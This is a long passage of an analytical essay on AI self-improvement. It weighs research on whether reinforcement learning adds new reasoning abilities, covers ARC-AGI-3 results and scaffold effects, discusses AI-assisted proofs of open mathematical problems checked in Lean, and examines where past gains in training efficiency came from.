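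Controlled experiments come closer to that question because the researchers know what the model could already do. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic problems in which made-up symbols stood for numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backward. The researchers taught some copies of a small model only one of these strategies and taught other copies both.

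Each group scored about 80% on easy problems. The copies taught both strategies did no better because they picked one at random. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the forward-only copies leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%. The copies taught both learned which strategy suited which problem and reached at least 95%. None of the copies taught only one strategy developed the other.

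This is good evidence for Yue's side, at least for small models. Still, I would not call the selection that reinforcement learning does minor. Choosing the right approach to a problem is a large part of research judgment, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed mainly because they chose badly.

New abilities might also come from combining old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to predict what functions do to a string of letters, then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had never seen, including longer ones, and the skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary training on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue's finding holds only on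 tasks where the original model already does well with repeated attempts.

But the model learned to combine skills only when it practiced combining them, not when it trained on the functions one at a time. That may explain the failures in *OMEGA* (2025), where models that practiced two mathematical skills separately usually could not solve problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that practicing separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practicing combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

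The boundary between old and new abilities is less clear when a problem takes many steps, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex solutions by improving the small steps that make them up. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it solves the whole problem about one time in a thousand. If training raises each step to 90%, it solves the problem about 35% of the time. No single step is new, but someone who saw only the final answers would think the model had gained a new ability.

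### Problems with zero successes

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation of the crossing curves. Training typically gives the model eight attempts at each problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. The problem is already solved as far as pass@256 is concerned, and further training on it can only make the model's answers less varied. Most training goes to problems like this, so pass@256 could fall even while the model learns something new.

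Their data suggest that both happen. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Late in training, nearly all the changes were losses of solvable problems. Over the last fifteen passes through the training problems, the average single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

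They call a problem "unsolvable" if the original model failed it 256 times, which is too strong. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 in a row. Training might have raised its success rate to one in fifty, which would still be sharpening. No finite number of failures can rule this out, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof of any provable statement.

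In practice, the distinction matters less when the original model was very unlikely to succeed. Raising a success rate from one in ten to nine in ten saves a few retries, but raising it from one in ten billion to one in ten gives people results they could not realistically have obtained by retrying. Self-improvement therefore depends on whether training makes more problems solvable within a realistic number of attempts. The evidence suggests that it sometimes does, more often with hard or combined problems than with easy ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes a similar position, calling the debate unresolved and saying the outcome depends on how close the original model already is to solving the task.

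The losses matter too, because a search depends on rare good ideas. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating three jobs separately: preserving rare solutions, making reliable ones more frequent, and discovering new ones. Most of the experiments here used open models far smaller than frontier models, so they provide little evidence about how many new solutions the largest training runs discover.

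### Four tests of understanding

Someone who understands a problem should need few trials. The woman who feels for the notches in the bicycle lock passes this test, and the thief fails it. But a neighbor who once saw the owner enter the code would need only one try, despite knowing nothing about locks. Language models are often in the neighbor's position because they have read so much. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of Chollet's puzzles, reports that while Google's Gemini 3 was working on an earlier version, its reasoning correctly matched a color to the number that stands for it in ARC's files. The prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

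The neighbor fails the test of transfer to new cases because they can't open the lock on the next bicycle. But this test misleads when the new cases closely resemble ones already practiced. A developer could have a model generate puzzles similar to ARC's, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times over. The model would then not have seen the private test puzzles themselves, but it would have practiced on many like them. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not.

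Another test is to ask for a prediction before the trial. An improver that understands a training recipe should be able to predict how much a change will help and which models it won't help. However, people can predict well from regularities they can't explain. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, apparently without knowing that the Earth's shadow caused them. Understanding does not guarantee good predictions either. A physicist can explain why dice tumble as they do but still be unable to predict a roll.

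Finally, someone who understands a result can usually explain it in a way that others can use. The woman could teach the thief her trick in a few minutes. But a student can recite a textbook proof without following it, and language models are trained on a great many textbooks. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewing subagent explained the main flaw correctly, but the agent writing the paper never changed course. Failing to explain a result also doesn't prove that someone lacks understanding, since most people who can ride a bicycle can't say how they stay upright.

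The tests are much harder to pass without understanding when they are used together than when they are used separately. A system that has memorized an answer can't transfer it to a new problem, and one that repeats a borrowed explanation usually fails when the next task requires acting on it.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC's designers care about the number of trials because a program can solve some of the puzzles by brute force. The winning program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-3 therefore consists of small video games with no instructions, and it scores players on how many actions they need.

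Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. At every turn the player presses a key, undoes a move or clicks on a cell, then sees what happens. Players have to work out the controls, rules and goal themselves. Later levels recombine what earlier ones introduced. *Schema* (2026), which evaluates an agent on the 25 public games, also describes this design. Another 110 games are private or semi-private. The designers rejected games that random play could win too easily. They aimed for less than one random win in 10,000 tries per level but allowed easier opening levels, including one that random play would beat once in 355 attempts.

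The score for a level compares the AI's actions with those of a typical successful human player:

*level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²*

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than a person, and later levels count for more. Official tests also stop an AI after five times the human number of actions, so they cut off brute-force search early.

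When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the semi-private games with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two scaffolds differ in what they let the model remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves when the history grew too long. A person in that position would have to work out the game again each turn from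 recent moves and brief notes. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but Astra's results support it. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

ARC Prize now reports both figures because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

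A scaffold can also contain the understanding itself. Researchers built a harness by hand around a few public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had supplied strategies that worked in the first game but not the second. The Provider Adapter appears to supply only memory, so I would give Astra itself most of the credit for the 99.9%.

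### How Astra does on the four tests

Astra easily passes the test of needing few trials. On the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it eventually won. It reports that this is still true of brute-force methods, but that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

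But the benchmark doesn't count thinking as an action. When its scaffold let it run code, Astra wrote search programs and planners for individual games. A model that has worked out the rules could test thousands of moves in such a program and then make only the best one. This is also brute force, but it starts after the hard part, inferring the rules from a few dozen moves. The 99.9% run looks less efficient when measured by cost instead of actions. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people received about $13 per game attempted and $5 for each one they completed.

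The evidence on transfer is good but limited. The semi-private games are new to the model and were designed to differ from the public ones. But a developer could have trained on many similar games, and no public information rules that out for Astra. All the games also have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike research.

In one maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This is encouraging, though Astra was not scored for it. As for explanation, its notes recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand. ARC Prize could read the notes, but it does not report giving them to another player to see whether they helped. That would be the real test of explanation, and it should be easy to run.

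This is much stronger evidence of efficient learning than there was for frontier models a year earlier, and people who cited Chollet's definition against those models should take it seriously. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and it is still exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

### If behavior passes every test

ARC Prize puts the word "understands" in quotation marks when it writes about frontier AI. Some philosophers would say the marks are unnecessary for any system that passes every test, because understanding something just is being able to learn it quickly, apply it to new cases, predict with it and explain it. We use the same standard for people. A teacher finds out whether a student understands fractions by setting unfamiliar problems and asking for an explanation, without examining the student's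 brain. On this view, anyone who demands more of a machine is asking for something no test could detect. Alan Turing took a similar approach in 1950, when he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of conversation.

The best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding is John Searle's, from 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook for matching incoming Chinese symbols with outgoing ones. The man's replies read like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Many critics objected that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, and so contain the whole system, and still not know what any of the words meant.

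Ned Block raised a different objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass a test of conversation by looking up every reply, yet few people would say it understood anything. So whether a system understands seems to depend on how it produces its answers as well as on what they are.

Block's machine is less of a practical worry because the number of entries it needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. With only ten possible remarks per turn, a ten-turn conversation needs ten billion entries, and a thirty-turn one needs 10^30. No real system could store 10^30 entries, so one that handles long, unfamiliar conversations must be using a far more compact method. People who equate understanding with behavior can reasonably say that by "understanding" they always meant a compact method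 that works on new cases.

Block's general point still holds despite this reply, because compact methods can differ too. It gives researchers a reason to look inside models as well as at their scores. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) does this for arithmetic and concludes that reinforcement learning improved the models' final choice of output without changing how they internally represent reasoning errors, which scores alone could not have shown.

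Forecasting self-improvement doesn't require settling whether Searle was right. A system that understood nothing in his sense would speed up research just as much if it kept passing the tests on new problems. But every set of tests is finite, so a system that relies on a shortcut and one that has grasped the underlying reason may behave identically until they reach a problem where the shortcut fails. Problems that need a new idea are the most likely to expose the difference.

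## What AI results in mathematics show about trial and error

Open problems in mathematics are a good place to look for that difference. They have no published solutions that a model could have memorized, and an agent can work on them without a laboratory or a training run. By 2026, computers could also check very long proofs with almost no risk of error.

The checking usually happens in Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes out every step of an argument. A small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules of logic. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

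Mathematicians also distinguished correct proofs from illuminating ones long before AI could produce either. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that the measure of success is whether the work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

### The unit distance counterexample

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can produce many such pairs. In a large grid of whole-number points, a point near the middle has 12 others at a distance of 5 (one of them is 3 across and 4 up) and 36 at a distance of 65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 65 turns that second distance into one unit. Larger grids and well-chosen distances give each point more of these neighbors, but their number grows more slowly than any fixed positive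 power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that do. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and published their own version. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, describe a construction that goes roughly like this:

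1. The square grid comes from a simple number system, the whole numbers together with the square root of −1. The proof replaces it with a sequence of much larger number systems, built from the solutions of more and more complicated equations.
2. Each system can be placed in the plane in many ways. The proof finds a large supply of numbers that have size 1 in all of them. Adding one of these to any point moves it exactly one unit.
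3. All the placements together form a grid in a space of many dimensions. The proof cuts out a region of this grid that is large enough for many points to stay inside it after such a move.
4. Flattening the region onto the plane turns each of those moves into a pair of points one unit apart.

The number of neighbors now grows as a fixed power of *n*. Most of the ingredients were already known, and coding theorists had used similar sequences of number systems for decades. Alon and colleagues identify a new ingredient, letting the systems grow without limit.

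The power is tiny, about 6 × 10^−38 in the one example that Alon and colleagues work out in full, so the proof guarantees an average of two neighbors per point only once *n* has about 5 × 10^36 digits. Will Sawin, one of the nine coauthors, has since sharpened the result, but the model can hardly have made the original discovery by trying out sets of points, so any searching it did was through ideas.

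Its written reasoning supports this. Before the proof existed, the reasoning already included grounds for expecting an approach to work: the best arrangements might require enormous number systems, which could be "a source of possible counterexamples". Most experts probably believed the conjecture, so they had less reason to look for one.

Alon and colleagues say the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. They also found the argument more complicated than necessary. Sawin noticed that one prime number was enough where the model had used many.

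### Others reuse the idea

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that people used the technique one week later to disprove another major conjecture, by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi, about sums and products. If a number may pair with itself, the numbers 1 to 5 have 9 different pairwise sums and 14 different products, while 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 have 15 sums and 9 products. The conjecture was that in any large set, at least one of the two counts is close to the maximum. Thomas Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues found sets of real numbers for which neither is.

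*Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the human disproof, also disproved the conjecture. But a key prompt included the unit distance proof and an instruction to disprove the conjecture with the same approach. The person who wrote the prompt had already chosen the problem, the answer and the method, which is most of what research judgment would have contributed.

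Another experiment suggests that organized persistence can reach the original idea. Stellar Colosseum is a scaffold that runs many agents in rounds and carries partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the scaffold, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, produced a 22-page draft on the unit distance problem after 15 rounds, with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. The researchers started after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew the problem was worth the effort. Still, one system apparently reached the idea in a single attempt and another reached it by building on failed attempts, which is a good reason not to treat insight and tenacity as opposites.

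### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about maps made from polynomials. One such map sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it equals 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it.

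On July 19 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5. Checking such a claim takes little insight, because anyone with algebra software can confirm that the determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, so the map has no inverse.

How Alpöge and Claude found the map is less clear. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that nobody has published the prompts and interactions behind such announcements. Claude might have derived the formula from a good idea or found it after thousands of failed attempts, and the formula alone doesn't show which. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* relates the result to AI's skill at searching a large space of possibilities within an existing framework, and calls it an open question whether AI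 can reliably supply new concepts.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, complained more broadly in a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that companies announce AI successes and omit failures. He added that they often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance, and that it can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

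Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, designed a test to fix most of this. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems that were still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help or internet access. It got one attempt per problem and could work until it had spent $300 or 72 hours.

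Lean's checking tool, Comparator, made cheating very difficult. It rejects proofs that change a definition to make the problem trivial, assume the result, or bypass Lean's kernel. GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

Solving two problems for at most $20,400 is impressive, since Bloom wanted each problem to be worth a paper in a good journal. But Astra failed on 66 others with up to three days for each, so tenacity on that budget was usually not enough. All attempts together have cost more than $220,000 and have reportedly solved five problems. That would be more than $44,000 per solution, compared with at most $10,200 in Astra's single pass, although some of the money was presumably spent on models that solved nothing.

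Astra may have had a 3% chance of solving every problem, or it may only ever have been able to solve the same two. One attempt per problem isn't enough to tell which. If the chance was 3% on every problem, a hundred attempts at each would solve about 95% of them, for up to $2 million. The five reported solutions suggest that trying again helps on some problems, but five is far too few to tell how many.

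The scores may also understate what the models can do. A model could find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while writing it in Lean, particularly if the argument relied on standard results that Mathlib lacks.

Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier project that instead ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection and resolved nine. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that their solutions only slightly modified well-known techniques. Trying everything works well on neglected problems, much as autoresearch was good at finding oversights in Karpathy's code. The unit distance problem was different because many mathematicians had worked on it.

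### Patience without a new idea

Some of the clearest evidence for tenacity comes from translating known proofs into Lean. According to the Indian Express, referees could not certify Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres. Hales and others then translated the proof into a form that a computer could check, which took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

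In August 2026 Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. It wrote 13 million lines, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. Wiles and his successors had supplied the ideas, which left an enormous number of small steps that Lean could check instantly. Filling them in took a lot of mathematical knowledge and more patience than most people would have had.

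### Claimed, checked and accepted

Three announcements in the autumn concerned much larger claims, and it helps to separate what Lean has checked from what mathematicians have accepted.

On September 8 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI says it has proved that a smooth flow can break down in this way.

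OpenAI released a Lean proof alongside the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two proofs do not correspond. Even if the Lean proof passes every check, the written argument may be wrong. They also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation from ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve.

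On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, announced their own Navier–Stokes result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as stronger than OpenAI's, while Tao calls the written version readable but incomplete. In September, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a post on Tao's blog What's new, traced Alpöge and Buckmaster's earlier results to work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so the strategy did not start with AI.

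OpenAI's release of October 6 contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. A sign error in one manuscript invalidated two others, and OpenAI withdrew all three the next day. By mid-October, OpenAI listed 300 of the remaining 719 main results as formalized in Lean. In November, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, warned that many of the October results had not yet gone through the strictest checks (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

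| Result | Claimed | Checked | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance counterexample | May 20 | By nine mathematicians | Yes |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | September 8 | In Lean, but Bastounis and colleagues dispute that this covers the written proof | Not settled |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | October 6 | 300 of 719 formalized by mid-October | No overall verdict |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | In Lean, by several independent programs | Lean experts are confident, but the Clay Institute had not recognized it by November 22 |

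### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. This function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

In Claude's first round of work on the problem, all of its roughly 650 ideas had reportedly failed. The effort still led to a new theorem about the zeros, which Anthropic announced in August as an unintended byproduct. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

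Alpöge began working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in earnest on October 6 and had a proof by November 16. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* says that he steered the search toward certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that Claude's share of the work grew over time. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his note, in which he writes that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

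Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that mathematicians had already proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. For ordinary whole numbers, "many times over" has no obvious meaning. Claude's idea was to imitate the method with a chain of constructions from another part of number theory. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude's idea connects distant subjects in a new way.

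Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. The final theorem uses the statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, so Claude could not have made the problem easier by rewording it. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Several kernels accepted it, including some independently written ones, and two tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement. A few of the longest checks were still running on November 22, but none had rejected it. The proof also covers a generalized hypothesis, though only for one family of functions.

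The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which is a good reason not to rely on the company's word alone. The Lean check removes most of the need to do so, but it can't show who had which idea.

Official acceptance will take longer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

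### What mathematicians want from a proof

At first nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," Tao said, comparing the work to strip-mining.

Tao had argued more generally for some time that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the solution. In an October lecture at Caltech, he described famous open problems as lighthouses, which guide people through unexplored mathematics but are not the destination. If AI reaches the solution too quickly, he argued, people may never explore the alternatives. Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* also reports Tao's concern that young mathematicians could lose years of work.

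De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, make a stronger claim about what a proof is. They argue that mathematicians historically had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true in order to prove it. Mathematicians could share those ideas, and anyone with the right training could check the argument without trusting anyone else. A formal proof can be valid without any of this. They say a proof should give people insight they can pass on, and that the AI proofs have not done so.

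That seems too sweeping for AI results in general. The unit distance proof meets their standard, since nine people rewrote it and others were using its central idea within a week or so. Even the Riemann proof may eventually meet it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, published on December 2, says that people had by then compressed the proof to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with extreme effort, and that some Fields Medalists were beginning to understand it. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields Medalist, expects more research to produce the answer first and the understanding afterward, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*.

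People also disagree about which part of mathematics is hard. In April, before any of these results, Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) described one of his own best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing a language to express it. Yau similarly thinks machines are much better at solving problems than at posing important ones.

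Other mathematicians mainly report that AI outpaces them. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist and one of the nine who checked the unit distance proof, says that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved on its first attempt a problem he had spent considerable time on. He worries most that people will stop developing deep expertise, leaving a vast literature that no human community understands. Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, is more cheerful and says that in his area the best models are at least as good as "a solid and indefatigable PhD student".

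### Does "only brute force" fit?

Brute force in the strict sense doesn't explain any of the major results. Each step multiplies the number of possible proofs, just as each wheel on the ten-wheel lock multiplies the number of codes, and the Riemann proof has about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, each with its own steps.

Lean makes the search much easier because it can check each lemma separately, which gives feedback before the whole proof is finished. But this feedback shows only that a lemma is true, and endlessly many true lemmas don't help prove the theorem. Someone or something has to choose which lemmas are worth proving, and that choice requires knowledge.

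Guided search with a lot of tenacity better describes the 650 failed ideas, the 15 rounds of Stellar Colosseum and the weeks that Alpöge and Claude spent on the Riemann hypothesis. It also fits the length of that proof. If people could shorten it more than fiftyfold in under two weeks, most of it was probably unneeded steps left over from a search, which a tireless system has no need to remove.

Gowers's two problems are harder to explain this way, and so are the October results, most of which reportedly took a single prompt each. A model can try and abandon many approaches in its private reasoning before it answers, so a single prompt may still involve a long search. Information about OpenAI's failures on other problems would help show how long these searches were, but Tao's complaint that failures go unreported applies here too.

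The results are also good evidence of conceptual understanding, at least if understanding is judged by behavior. The unit distance idea came with a reason to expect it to work, and people could apply it to another problem. Claude's idea for the Riemann hypothesis was to take a method from one setting and use it in another where it had no obvious meaning. In March, Tao had said that the Riemann hypothesis was worth prizing partly because solving it would probably take new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Anyone who expected search to stall at such problems has to account for Claude's idea.

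They can fairly reply that Alpöge, a specialist with years of training in number theory, steered the work by choosing the problem and the early directions. None of these cases shows an AI system deciding for itself which question mathematicians should ask next, which is close to the judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found missing. The work is probably best described as a search guided by a great deal of mathematical understanding, with people still making many of the largest choices.

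### Why a theorem doesn't improve the next model

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would improve our understanding of prime numbers, but it wouldn't change a model's weights, its training recipe or the chips it runs on. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication did speed up Gemini's training, but only because that training already relied on matrix multiplication.

A company could use the proofs as training data, since the kernel has confirmed that they are correct. The next model might then be better at proofs, but not necessarily at improving AI. *Understanding AI* suggests that solving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimization behind better models, but also that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Finding out whether it extends to AI research would require testing the next model on that work.

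AI research also has no kernel, only slower and less reliable tests such as short training runs. In *Terence Tao*, an interview from March, Patel gives an example from astronomy of how an early test can mislead. When Copernicus put the Sun at the center of the solar system, his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older system. Kepler's later work fixed the problem. An agent that kept only the changes that improved its score would have rejected Copernicus's model.

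## Whether self-improvement would target model architecture or domain science

A short training run can test an idea in AI research in five minutes, although the field has no proof checker. Most of biology has no test this fast, because cells take days to grow and clinical trials take years. This difference in speed is the main reason to expect self-improving AI to work on AI before it works on other sciences.

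### How many experiments fit into a year

An agent that runs five-minute experiments back to back, as in autoresearch, completes about 105,000 a year. The other times in this table are rough illustrations.

| Experiment | Time for one | Number in a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Small training run | 5 minutes | 105,000 |
| Medium training run | 1 day | 365 |
| Wet-lab experiment | 2 weeks | 26 |
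| Full-scale training run | 3 months | 4 |

At autoresearch's success rate of one in 35, the small runs would produce about 3,000 improvements a year, although the easy ones would run out long before that. A biologist with the same success rate who ran 26 experiments a year would have a 53% chance of finding at least one improvement in that time. She could test a thousand samples in each experiment, but she could still use the results of one experiment to plan the next only about 26 times a year.

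Gains in AI research also help the improver make further gains. Karpathy's 11% cut in training time allows about 12% more training runs on the same machines, whereas a new antibiotic doesn't allow more experiments. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that AI researchers can optimize a system directly against the metric they use to judge it, while practical and ethical constraints prevent this in medicine. The drawback is that performance improves faster than anyone's understanding of it.

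This argument is weakest in the last row of the table. A full-scale training run takes longer than many laboratory experiments, so the speed advantage depends on small runs predicting the results of large ones, which they often fail to do for architecture.

### Where past efficiency gains came from

An earlier estimate held that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions responsible. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern Transformer with an older version of that component, and measured how much more computation the model needed. Most of the newer components reduced computation by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

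The missing savings seem to come from changes that help more as models grow. The most important was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest standard in the experiments, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the savings multiply to about 3,360:

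- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers saved a factor of 352, or about 8.5 doublings of efficiency.
- A better balance between model size and data saved a factor of 3.7, or 1.9 doublings. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on.
- The remaining changes saved a factor of 2.6, or 1.4 doublings.

A single change in architecture therefore accounts for 72% of the doublings. This is the best evidence that architecture is worth targeting. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures.

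Genewein and colleagues instead attribute the gains largely to many small changes. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because Gundlach's total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which leaves room for many small improvements. The largest models in Gundlach's experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352 figure depends on a long extrapolation, and a modest error in the measured trend would change it a lot. The study also included no experiments on training data and left out reinforcement learning, two areas where developers have made much of their recent progress.

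### Why a small test can miss a large gain

Suppose an old design needs an amount of computation *C* to reach some standard, and a new design needs only a fixed multiple of *C*^0.8. The saving is the first amount divided by the second:

*saving = constant × C^0.2*

Each tenfold increase in *C* then multiplies the saving by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. If the new design saves a factor of 5 in a small test, it will save a factor of about 79 in a run a million times larger.

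Under the same formula, a design that is better at large scale can look worse in a small test. If the constant is lower, the new design might need twice as much computation as the old one in the small test, break even at 32 times that scale, and need only about an eighth as much at a million times. Autoresearch would discard it after five minutes. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such algorithms may exist, and that limits on computing power would make them harder to discover and to use.

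Gains can also shrink in longer runs, since a five-minute run favors changes that help early in training. Improvements also overlap, so combining them can save less than their individual results suggest. In Gundlach's experiments, the individual savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the combined changes saved only a factor of 7.9.

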